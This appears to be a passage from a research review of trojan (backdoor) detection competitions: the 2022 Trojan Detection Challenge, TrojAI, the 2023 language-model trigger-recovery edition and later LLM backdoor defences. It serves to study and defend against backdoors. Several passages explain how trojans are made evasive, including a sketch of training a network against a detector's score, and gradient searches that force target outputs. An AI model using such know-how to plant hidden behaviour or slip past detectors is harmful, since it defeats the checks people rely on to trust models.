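Mazeika and colleagues say that all the winning methods still beat the organisers' baseline trojans after accounting for the flaw. They do not give the corrected scores or each detector's AUROC, but the published figures set limits on the corrected scores. Di Tang's highest AUROC across the three detectors was 49.3%, so the corrected score is at least 50.7%. For NJUST and HRI, it is at least 52.6% and 54.2%. If the correction left the baseline's 73.9% unchanged, each winner's corrected score was below that.

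These limits are wide. If one of the simple detectors had an AUROC of 35% on Di Tang's networks, the corrected score would be 65%, and NJUST's method might have been the harder one to detect. The organisers' statement is evidence that entrants improved on the baseline, but it does not establish how close to undetectable the winning trojans were, even for these three detectors.

The corrected score is also biased, because it counts random deviations in both directions. Three detectors that were guessing would give a corrected score of about 54% on average with samples of this size, so a score of 54% should not count as evidence of detection.

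It also assumes that the defender knows which way to read each detector. That is reasonable for someone who has examples of the attacker's work, as MNTD does in this track. Someone who has downloaded a single suspicious network doesn't know whether its maker overdid the disguise. They could flag networks that are unusual in either direction, but this is much less effective. If a detector's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for both groups, and its AUROC is 70% when read the right way, it drops to

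0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58,

or 58%, when the defender has to allow for both directions. The flaw therefore matters most for the question the track was meant to answer, which is how different the trojaned networks really were from the clean ones. It matters less for a defender who would have run the detectors as published and missed the trojans anyway.

### The case for a public contest in building trojans

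The organisers wanted to know whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage in trojan detection. On the Trojan Detection Challenge website, they ask, "How hard is it to detect hidden functionality that is trying to stay hidden?" A contest for detectors alone cannot answer this, because its result depends on how well the organisers hid their trojans. According to the conference listing, Mazeika and colleagues had planned to challenge the entrants' detectors with a new kind of trojan, the "Minimal Trojan". Adding a track for attackers meant the difficulty no longer depended only on the organisers' ingenuity.

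The organisers trained MNTD on the submitted networks, which made the test harder for attackers than most real situations would be. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge website, the top submissions would therefore help show how hard detection is.

The obvious objection to the track is that it paid people to develop better attacks. Mazeika and colleagues raise this themselves and compare the track to gain-of-function research, biology experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities and are controversial when the organism is a dangerous virus. They think the track's benefits "far outweigh the security concerns" and give several reasons.

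Restricting submissions to digit classifiers limits the damage the networks themselves could do. It does less to limit the risk from the methods, because a way of hiding trojans in a digit classifier may also work elsewhere. In the other tracks, the organisers had used one general approach to hide trojans in three quite different types of network, across all four image collections.

The competition gave some support to their expectation that defenders will catch up, since entrants had a detector for NJUST's trojans within weeks. But a newer detector doesn't help someone who downloads a network and checks it only with an older one.

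Mazeika and colleagues also point out that they designed the competition for researchers and supplied resources to make further work easy, which they describe as preventative security. The starter kit and datasets make research easier on both detection and attacks, and the organisers do not argue that defenders benefit more.

Their most general argument is that defenders are better off knowing whether undetectable trojans are possible, because they could then learn who is able to mount such an attack and how to limit the damage. For example, a defender who knows that no scan is reliable can refuse networks from unknown sources or train their own. This is probably the strongest of the four arguments because it holds even if defenders never catch up, though it does require the attackers' side of the contest to produce knowledge that defenders can use.

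Prize-winning teams had to share their methods with the organisers but did not have to publish them. The overview paper describes several of the winning detectors but does not explain how any of the winning evasive entries worked. That makes the methods harder to misuse, but researchers who want to build defences against them have to start from the scores or ask the teams.

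## The Final Round: the entrants' detectors against an evasive entry

In the Trojan Detection Track, entrants' detectors had learned from labelled examples of the same trojans they later had to find. In the Evasive Trojans Track, entrants' trojans only had to escape three detectors that the organisers had picked in advance. For the Final Round, the organisers trained new networks with one of the best evasive methods and asked entrants to find the trojans.

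### How the round worked

The organisers trained 1,000 MNIST digit classifiers and trojaned half of them, using equal numbers of patch and blended triggers. The Trojan Detection Challenge record page lists the set as an 851-megabyte download, so each network is a little under a megabyte and has roughly 200,000 parameters. The triggers and target labels followed the same distribution as in the detection track. mmazeika told participants that the main change was the method of inserting the trojans.

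The Final Round had no training set. The organisers wrote on the challenge website that they expected participants to use their Primary Round methods "without modification", and on the competition page that the leaderboard was not intended for developing new detectors.

Each team could make five submissions between 1 and 4 November. Mantas Mazeika had postponed the round by four days to give the organisers time to prepare the networks, and he confirmed that the best of the five would count. Teams almost certainly could not see their scores between submissions. In *The Final Round has started*, mmazeika (2022) announced that the format was the same as in the Primary Round's test phase, when scores had been hidden, and the organisers published the leaderboards only in late November. A team therefore could not tune a detector to the test labels, although it could hedge by submitting five different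 detectors.

### Why the trojans came from NJUST

The organisers had said on the Trojan Detection Challenge website that they would use the solution of the first-place team in the Evasive Trojans Track. They actually used the method of NJUST, which came second, behind Di Tang. (NJUST's initials match those of Nanjing University of Science and Technology.)

Mazeika and colleagues describe the choice inconsistently. In their account of the datasets, they say they used one of the top three methods and name NJUST, but elsewhere in the paper they call it "the winning method". Both descriptions are true if "winning" means prize-winning, since the top three teams in each track won prizes, but this is not what the website had announced.

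The organisers do not give a reason for the change. They say that NJUST's method greatly improved on the baseline trojans, but so did Di Tang's. On 27 October, mmazeika wrote that the organisers were still verifying the winners' submissions to finalise the rankings, and the Final Round dataset came out four days later, so they may have had to choose before they knew who had won. Alternatively, they may have picked the method whose code was easiest to run.

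Another possibility is that the organisers already knew the evasive track's scoring was flawed, because it rewarded entrants for pushing two simple detectors below 50%, and judged NJUST's trojans harder to detect. There is a small hint that they counted NJUST as a winner. They had promised first-place teams co-authorship of the overview paper, and one of the paper's authors has an e-mail address at the Nanjing university, though that author could have belonged to a different team.

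The change also complicated a prize rule. The first-place evasive team could enter the Final Round but not win a prize in it, because detecting its own trojans might give it an unfair advantage. The rule assumed that the organisers would use that team's trojans. Read literally, it excluded Di Tang, which had no inside knowledge of these networks, but allowed NJUST, which did, to win a prize. The organisers do not say how they applied the rule. The NeurIPS listing of the workshop programme includes talks by "two first-place teams" for the Final Round, so Di Tang evidently kept its place in the ranking, whether or not it received any money.

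The change probably made the final round a better test of the detectors, because Di Tang's score would have meant very little if the organisers had used Di Tang's own trojans.

### Results

Mazeika and colleagues report these scores. The last column is calculated from them, as for the Trojan Detection Track.

| Detector | Type | AUROC (%) | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
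| Di Tang | Team | 100.00 | 12 or fewer |
| IUB | Team | 100.00 | 12 or fewer |
| Exness | Team | 99.7 | About 750 |
| Neural Cleanse | Baseline | 60.3 | About 99,000 |
| MNTD | Baseline | 49.8 | About 125,500 |
| ABS | Baseline | 49.0 | About 127,500 |

With 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. MNTD and ABS therefore performed at chance. Neural Cleanse did clearly better than chance, but not by enough to be useful. It looks for small patterns, so it plausibly could not detect blended triggers at all. In that case, its AUROC on patch triggers would have been about 71%, since the overall score is the average of the AUROCs on the two trigger types.

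The baseline detectors had each scored 13 or 14 points higher on the organisers' own trojans in the Trojan Detection Track. The comparison is imperfect because those scores cover four image collections and the final-round scores cover only digits. But Mazeika and colleagues also write that all three detectors did significantly worse on NJUST's trojans than on the organisers' baseline evasive trojans.

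The server had not run Neural Cleanse or ABS in the Evasive Trojans Track, so NJUST got no credit for evading them. Yet ABS could not detect NJUST's trojans, and Neural Cleanse barely could. NJUST's method of evading MNTD and two simple detectors apparently also worked against detectors that search for triggers. It did not work against the three leading teams' detectors.

Exness's 750 misordered pairs could come from as few as two badly ranked networks. Exness won the Trojan Detection Track with an AUROC of 99.98% by training simple regressors on summary statistics of each layer's parameters. If it used the same detector in the final round, the new trojans may not have lowered its accuracy at all. Its roughly 50 misordered pairs in the Trojan Detection Track could all have been pairs of digit classifiers, in which case its AUROC on the digit classifiers was already 99.7%.

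The overview paper reports only the top three teams' scores for the final round. QCRI and HRI, which took second and third place in the Trojan Detection Track, are not among them. They may not have entered, or their detectors may have done worse on the new trojans. The published scores therefore don't show how well a typical good detector worked on NJUST's trojans.

### The IUB detector

IUB's initials match those of Indiana University Bloomington, and one author of the overview paper has an Indiana University address. The published description of IUB's detector is one sentence by Mazeika and colleagues, who call it "a deep time series classifier" that worked directly on network parameters.

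A time series is a list of numbers in a fixed order, such as a heart monitor's readings, and a time series classifier sorts such lists into categories, such as healthy and irregular heartbeats. IUB presumably listed each network's parameters, about 200,000 numbers, and trained a neural network to classify the lists as trojaned or clean. The classifier needs the numbers to be in a fixed order, but they don't have to be measurements over time.

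Mazeika and colleagues do not specify the architecture. Many deep time series classifiers slide small filters along the list and average the results. A very simple filter might subtract each number from the one before it and replace negative results with zero. For the list 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, the differences are 0.2, −0.3 and 0, which become 0.2, 0 and 0, with an average of about 0.07. A real classifier would learn hundreds of filters in several layers, and its last layer would combine the averages into a score.

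If IUB's classifier worked like this, it had far fewer values to learn than a classifier with a separate coefficient for each parameter, because each filter uses the same few numbers everywhere in the list. It would also depend less on the order of the network's hidden units, which is arbitrary. Reordering the units of a convolutional layer moves blocks of weights within the list but leaves most neighbouring numbers together, so the averages hardly change. Huster and colleagues dealt with the arbitrary order by sorting the weights, which they found highly effective.

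The Exness team chose its summary statistics by hand, whereas a classifier of this kind would learn its own from examples. This may explain IUB's slightly higher score, though the difference is only two networks' worth of errors.

### What the detectors learned from

A deep classifier needs labelled examples, and the organisers provided none for this round. Mazeika and colleagues do not say what IUB trained on. The obvious source is the Primary Round, whose detection track had 250 labelled MNIST networks, half of them trojaned. The rules let teams combine datasets from different tracks. That would add about 250 trojaned MNIST networks from the target label and trigger synthesis tracks and 200 clean ones from the evasive track, for a total of about 700. The organisers had made all the trojaned networks with their own method.

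IUB could also have learned from the Final Round networks. The competition's rules allowed clustering and pseudo-labelling on the unlabelled test networks, and the organisers announced no exception for this round. It is debatable whether this would count as using a method "without modification", but it probably would if the team's Primary Round detector already included this step.

The organisers presumably trained MNTD on their own trojans too, although they do not say so. If they did, MNTD and the teams started from similar examples. MNTD performed at chance, while the best teams' detectors were almost perfect.

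If IUB trained only on the organisers' trojans, its detector recognised the parameter changes made by NJUST's trojans even though a different team had devised the method. That would be good evidence that trojans of this general type change a network's parameters in similar ways. If IUB relied on pseudo-labelling or clustering, the result shows only that NJUST's trojaned networks differed from clean ones in some consistent way that could be found by comparing hundreds of networks. The Exness score supports the first reading if Exness did not use the test networks for pseudo-labelling or clustering, but whether it did is not known.

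### Di Tang's detector

Di Tang, a team that shares its name with one of the overview paper's authors, was the only team to take first place both in building trojans and in detecting them. Mazeika and colleagues name Exness and IUB, but not Di Tang, when they discuss detectors that work directly on parameters, so Di Tang's detector may have used a different approach, possibly trigger inversion. Apart from its score, the only public record of the detector appears to be the team's ten-minute talk at the December workshop, which the organisers recorded.

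A team that had spent months making trojaned networks resemble clean ones would know which differences were hardest to remove, and could look for those in NJUST's networks. The rules prohibited detection teams from training additional networks, so the team should not have been able to use its own evasive networks as training examples.

### What the organisers concluded

Mazeika and colleagues conclude, after the detection results and again after the Final Round, that a trojan that is highly evasive against existing detectors "may still be beaten by developing new detectors". The success of Exness and IUB also suggests to them that it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the parameters, which they call "good news for defenders".

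Both conclusions are hedged, and the first is well supported. It requires only one example of a trojan that evaded the old detectors but not the new ones, and in the Final Round two published detectors performed at chance on the same 1,000 networks that two teams ranked almost without error.

The detectors that Di Tang, IUB and Exness built were reliable in this round, so its results don't show that trojan detectors in general are unreliable. Neural Cleanse, MNTD and ABS were unreliable on these networks, and checking NJUST's networks with any of the three would have revealed little or nothing.

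### Who moved last

The second conclusion goes further than the first, and the Final Round is weaker evidence for it. NJUST designed its trojans to escape MNTD and the two simple detectors, because these determined its score. None of the three examines a network's parameters, so hiding the trojans there would not have improved the score. NJUST's method is not public, so it may have tried to hide them there anyway. The round shows that NJUST left a mark in the parameters when it was not rewarded for hiding one, but it is little evidence of whether an attacker who tried could have removed the mark.

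NJUST also had no opportunity to respond. The Evasive Trojans Track closed on 24 October, according to its Trojan Detection Challenge page, a week before the Final Round began. The leading detectors were still private then, and the workshop talks about them were more than six weeks away. Only the defenders had a chance, at least in principle, to adapt to the other side's methods.

An attacker who had a copy of IUB's detector could try to train against it. Let w be the parameters of the trojaned network and D(w) the detector's score, which is higher for more suspicious networks. The attacker would then minimise

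loss on ordinary images + loss on triggered images + μ · D(w),

where μ sets how much weight to give to evasion. If D is an ordinary deep network, gradient descent can follow its score directly, adjusting the parameters to make the network look clean while preserving the trojan. The Exness detector looks easier still to fool. If it used about 80 statistics per network, the attacker would have to bring 80 numbers close to their usual values for clean networks and would have about 200,000 parameters with which to do it.

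The defender could then retrain the detector on the new trojans or switch to other statistics. If the defender used Huster and colleagues' sorted weights, for instance, the attacker would have to match the whole distribution of values in each layer. The outcome might simply depend on which side adapted last.

There is some evidence against this, though. MNTD moved last in the Evasive Trojans Track, because the server trained it on each team's submitted networks, and it still did no better than chance. Training on the latest trojans was not enough for a detector that uses only a network's outputs on a few images. The detectors that used the parameters had much more information, and an attacker can't withhold the parameters from someone who downloads the network. The organisers had also trained their own trojaned networks to resemble clean ones, and Exness still detected them almost perfectly.

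The organisers cite theoretical work by Goldwasser and colleagues that suggests the opposite, since it describes trojans that no practical test would find, at least in simple cases. Repeating the evasive track with the Exness and IUB detectors on the server, retrained on every submission as MNTD was, could test the organisers' second conclusion more directly.

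## How far the results apply beyond the competition

Even in the Final Round, teams had to sort 1,000 networks of a known type and knew that half contained a trojan. Someone checking whether a single network from a model-sharing library is safe has none of this help.

### Checking a single unknown network

Teams in the Trojan Detection Track could learn from 250 labelled networks per image collection, but a defender with an unfamiliar network would have to create such a set first. Huster and colleagues' weight classifier needed only about 50 networks, but even that many would take a long time to train. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, gives a training time of 5 to 10 hours for even a simple TrojAI network on an A100, a graphics processor for data centres, so 50 of them would take 250 to 500 hours. Some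 of the 50 would also need trojans, and the defender would have to guess what kind the attacker had used.

Because teams knew the proportion of trojaned networks, they could in effect flag the 500 test networks with the highest scores. Someone checking a single network can't interpret a score of, say, 0.7 without knowing how clean networks of that type usually score.

Each team could learn from the labelled networks which method worked on which image dataset, and most winning entries used more than one method. A defender who meets a new architecture has to choose a method without that information.

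Some later TrojAI research addressed the single-model case. According to Reese and colleagues, one of the most successful methods trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect model and then tests statistically for differences between the students and the original. Presumably, students trained only on ordinary inputs copy the normal behaviour but not the trojan, because the trigger never appears in their training data. Most teams also adapted their detectors to work with few or no poisoned examples. Reese and colleagues still describe this kind of detection as theoretically very challenging, especially if the attacker hides the trojan with cryptographic methods.

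### What an alarm means when trojans are rare

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 models in a library contains a trojan, though the true share could be much lower, and that a detector catches every trojaned model and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. In a scan of 100,000 models, it would flag all 100 trojaned models and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 9% of the 1,099 flagged models would contain a trojan.

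The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = π · t / (π · t + (1 − π) · f),

where π is the share of models that contain a trojan, t is the share of trojaned models that the detector catches, and f is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. The table applies it to a detector that catches every trojan.

| Share of models with a trojan | Right alarms if f is 1% | Right alarms if f is 0.1% |
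|---|---|---|
| Half, as in the competition | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% |

The AUROC is the same whatever the value of π, so a detector can have an excellent AUROC and still produce mostly false alarms.

The competition's detection test set was also too small to show whether a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough for this use. Even if a detector flagged none of the 500 clean networks in the set, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, if 1 network in 1,000 had a trojan, only about one in seven flagged networks would have one. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean networks with no false alarms.

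Those 3,000 networks would also have to resemble the clean models that people download, which vary much more than the competition's. Reese and colleagues write that false positives remained a problem throughout TrojAI. One cause was "natural trojans", accidental shortcuts in clean networks, such as the antler patterns that ABS found. Compression probably also causes false alarms, because removing some of a network's weights or storing them with less precision can make the weight distribution look like that of a trojaned network.

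An alarm that is right 9% of the time can still be useful, because it raises the probability of a trojan from 0.1% to 9%. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis, which is fast, to select suspicious models, and then running trigger inversion on those models, which is slow but produces a pattern that a person can test. If the second detector also caught every trojan and wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, it would reduce the 999 false alarms to about ten, and 91% of the remaining alarms would be right. This assumes the two detectors make mistakes independently, which is plausible if one uses the weights and the other the network's behaviour, but a natural trojan might show up in both.

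### How TrojAI's detectors did on networks they were not built for

TrojAI's evaluators tested how over-specialised detectors were by running those submitted to each of three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the networks from the other two. They could not include rounds on other tasks because a detector built for image classifiers does not run on, for example, object detectors.

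The measure was cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the detector gave the correct answer, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. The programme's target was 0.345, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 71% for the correct answer.

Detectors had mixed results on rounds other than their own. One team's December 2020 detectors did well on that round but poorly on the two others, and another team's February 2021 detectors did well on that round but not on the earlier ones. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's first detectors did poorly on the February 2021 networks, but by February 2021 the team had detectors that also worked well on the August 2020 networks and fairly well on the December ones. Teams had seen the earlier rounds by then, so doing well on them was easier than handling a new type of network.

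A detector with poor cross-entropy may still have ranked the networks well but given probabilities that were all too high or too low. A good ranking doesn't help much when someone has only one network to check, because they need the probability itself to be about right.

The evaluators also looked for over-fitting in the February 2021 round by running each detector on the training networks, the test networks and a third set that teams never had access to. Detectors often did better on the training networks than on the other two sets. Three successive entries from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did very well on the training networks but poorly on the others, and the team met the target only with a later entry that did worse in training. Scores on the test networks were not noticeably better than on the third set, so teams had apparently not tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.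 In the 2022 challenge, the top detection scores were close to perfect on new networks, so this kind of over-fitting cannot have been a serious problem for the top detectors. Over-specialisation could still be a serious problem, because every network in the detection track came from the same organisers.

Reese and colleagues also found that many detectors worked well across different architectures and image sources but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of training epochs (passes through the data), the network's accuracy, the kind of trigger and the level of noise. Anyone who trains a network can choose most of these freely. The evidence is limited, since the evaluators analysed only around 300 of the roughly 900 million different networks that they estimate the February 2021 round's settings allowed.

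### Other kinds of network and less reliable trojans

TrojAI later covered text, reinforcement learning (where a network learns by trial and error to act in an environment) and computer security. The table shows the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in some TrojAI rounds.

| Type of network | Round | Best AUROC with trigger inversion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | February 2021 | 93 |
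| Judging the sentiment of a text | March 2021 | 95 |
| Question answering | September 2021 | 92 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 96 |
| Reinforcement learning | August 2023 | 100 |
| Android malware detection | November 2023 | 99 |
| Network traffic classification | February 2024 | 71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 100 |

Searching for a trigger evidently works on many kinds of network, but the teams had to do significant work to adapt their detectors to each new kind. Each score also comes from a detector that its team had prepared for that round, as in the 2022 challenge.

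Both teams in the table for the language-model round had an AUROC of 100%, meaning their detectors ranked every trojaned model above every clean one. But their cross-entropies were 0.28 and 0.32, not far below the target, so the detectors typically gave the correct answer a probability of only about 75%.

Most of this research, like the 2022 challenge, used trojans that work almost every time. But an attacker who can try a trigger many times may accept one that works only occasionally, and a weaker trojan may be harder to find. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tested this for TrojAI with models that the programme had excluded because their trojans were too unreliable.

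For question-answering models, the weaker trojans made surprisingly little difference. The evaluators ran every submitted detector, and the median drop in AUROC was less than five percentage points. For large language models, they tested the four best detectors, all of which had an AUROC of 100% on the original test set. On the models with weaker trojans, their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. With only 12 of these models, each detector's AUROC has a large random error, but a fall from 100% to about 50% is too large to explain that way.

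### The 2023 edition: forcing the output without finding the trigger

The next edition of the Trojan Detection Challenge moved to language models and asked entrants to find the triggers. Entrants received a version of Pythia, an open language model, with 1.4 or 6.9 billion parameters depending on the subtrack. The organisers had planted 1,000 trojans in each. Each trojan paired a trigger string with a target string, which the model would write when given the trigger. One trigger is a harmless sentence about investing income, and its target is a command for a Linux computer.

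There were 100 target strings with ten triggers each. Entrants knew all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers. According to the competition's CodaLab page, they submitted 20 guesses per target, each 5 to 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

Two measures decided the ranking, and both used BLEU, a score for how many words and phrases two texts share. For each true trigger, recall takes the closest of the entrant's 20 guesses and measures their similarity. The reverse-engineered attack success rate, or REASR, measures how closely the model's output matches the target string when it receives a guessed trigger. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, give the following scores:

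| Method | Recall (%) | REASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 16.7 | 98.7 |
| UAT (baseline) | 13.1 | 3.0 |
| GBDA (baseline) | 11.6 | 5.6 |
| PEZ (baseline) | 10.5 | 5.2 |

Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have a recall of 14% to 17%, because they share some words with the true triggers by chance. The winning team could make the model write almost any of the target strings, but by this measure it had no measurable success at finding the organisers' triggers. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), by a team that won the smaller subtrack and came second in the larger one, reports that no entrant had a recall above 17%, so no other team had measurable success either.

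The gap exists because many strings other than the true trigger also force the target. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens, and a search only has to find one that works. The leading teams used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which starts with a string and uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacements for each token. It then tries a sample of these, keeps the one that makes the target most likely, and repeats. This procedure does not favour the organisers' trigger over other strings that work.

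Straznickas and colleagues started the search at the true triggers to test whether these were at least the best among nearby strings. In the final version of the smaller model, the search stayed at only about 33% of the true triggers and otherwise moved to a string that worked better. In the development-phase version, it stayed at 5.5%. The organisers had trained the final models further to resist such searches, which evidently helped, but not enough to make the true triggers stand out.

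The best teams in 2022 were also much better at identifying the target label than at locating the trigger, though the gap was smaller.

The 2023 entrants also had help that a real defender would lack. They had a complete list of the target strings, examples of the triggers, and the original model from before the organisers planted the trojans. Straznickas and colleagues suspect that detecting whether a model contains a trojan is much easier than finding its trigger. The 2023 edition did not test that kind of detection, so its low recall is no evidence against the 2022 detection results.

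### The European Space Agency competition

Trigger recovery had much better results in a competition on forecasting models, which the European Space Agency ran from May to August 2025 (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026, *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*). The organisers trained a clean model to predict three channels of readings from a spacecraft, then made 45 trojaned copies by training it further on data with a hidden pattern. Each copy had its own trigger, a wave or pulse of 75 time steps. When an attacker adds the trigger to the recent readings, the trojaned model repeats the same pattern in its forecast, which could mislead ground controllers into expecting a problem with the spacecraft.

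The 217 teams had to reconstruct the triggers and were scored on their average error across all points, with the error at each point measured as a fraction of the trigger's range and capped at 1. The winner, AmbrosM, had an error of 0.044, about a quarter of the 0.173 scored by an answer of all zeros. The organisers' baseline, a search method adapted from Neural Cleanse, scored 0.150. Half the teams did no better than the all-zeros answer.

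This task was easier than the 2022 and 2023 ones in an important way, because the effect of the trojan was a copy of the trigger. Let f be the trojaned model, X some ordinary readings and δ a guess at the trigger. The difference in the forecasts with and without the guess is

G(δ) = f(X + δ) − f(X).

If δ is the true trigger, then G(δ) is approximately δ, because the model repeats it. AmbrosM started with 35 simple shapes, such as steps and square waves, improved the best ones with local search and gradient descent, and then repeatedly applied G to the result. If the guess is close enough to the true trigger, each round can bring it closer.

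An image classifier outputs only class scores, which contain no copy of the trigger to guide a search. Entrants also knew the trigger's length and had the clean model, and AmbrosM used people's tendency to design simple shapes. The result is therefore good evidence that defenders can recover triggers when a model's output reproduces them, but weak evidence about recovering patch triggers.

### Which of the 2022 methods are still in use

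Trigger inversion is the most widely used of the 2022 approaches in the recent research on language models, but it needs a substitute for the list of labels. Neural Cleanse could run one search per class. A language model can write any text, so the defender does not know what output to search for. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, a 2026 paper, replaces the target label with a score for how harmful the output is. The search looks for the token sequence m that maximises

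Maliciousness(L(m ⊕ x)),

where x is an ordinary prompt, L is the language model and ⊕ means putting m in front of x. The search can always put the trigger at the front because the position turned out to matter very little.

This approach would probably miss a trojan that makes a model write subtly faulty code, because a general measure of harm would not detect the fault. Finding a string that produces harmful text does not prove that a model has a trojan, because optimised strings can also make clean models misbehave. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites other recent scanners alongside Neural Cleanse and K-Arm, including BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's target instead of the trigger.

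Weight statistics are also still in use. Reese and colleagues describe how the Indiana University Bloomington (IUB) group in TrojAI computed the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of each block of weights, along with histograms and measures from matrix algebra. The group gave these numbers to classifiers, including two for time series, InceptionTime and ROCKET. IUB's detector in the Final Round was also a time series classifier, so it may have come from the same line of research.

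Weight analysis did worse on large models, as Huster and colleagues had suspected. Researchers now often look only at the changes that fine-tuning makes to a public model. Many people share only these changes, in a compact file called a LoRA adapter. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites two 2026 papers on detecting trojans in adapters from their weights. A defender with the original model can subtract its weights from the fine-tuned model's, which was impossible with the 2022 networks. Detection is still hard because legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights too. Straznickas and colleagues had the original model in 2023 and still could not work out what the organisers had done to it.

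The MNTD idea of training one network to evaluate others has moved partly from detection to repair. One TrojAI system learned from 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them trojaned, to correct a network's internal activations when an input contained a trigger. It scored 0.94 or 0.97 (Reese and colleagues give both figures) on the programme's combined measure of trojan removal and preserved accuracy, compared with 0.52 for removing some of the weights. Like the 2022 detectors, it needed a large set of labelled networks. For detection, TrojAI settled on weight analysis and trigger inversion.

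Several newer defences for language models are not based on any of the 2022 methods. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, argue that most existing defences suit classifiers and do badly on models that generate text. Their method monitors a model in use and raises an alarm when the model produces a run of tokens with unusually high and steady confidence, as trojaned models do when they write a memorised target. It can find a trojan only after someone has used the trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) proposes a test that feeds a model's outputs back to it as inputs and needs no access to the weights. According to *BackFlush* (2026), current detectors mostly assume narrow kinds of trigger, and many depend on repeated fine-tuning or an exhaustive search.

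Reese and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting trojans in language models, despite the perfect AUROCs in their table. They write that the number of possible inputs, and triggers such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The trojans in the April 2024 round had to work more than 95% of the time, which probably made them easier to find. TrojAI also did not cover reasoning models, AI agents or models with more than about seven billion parameters.
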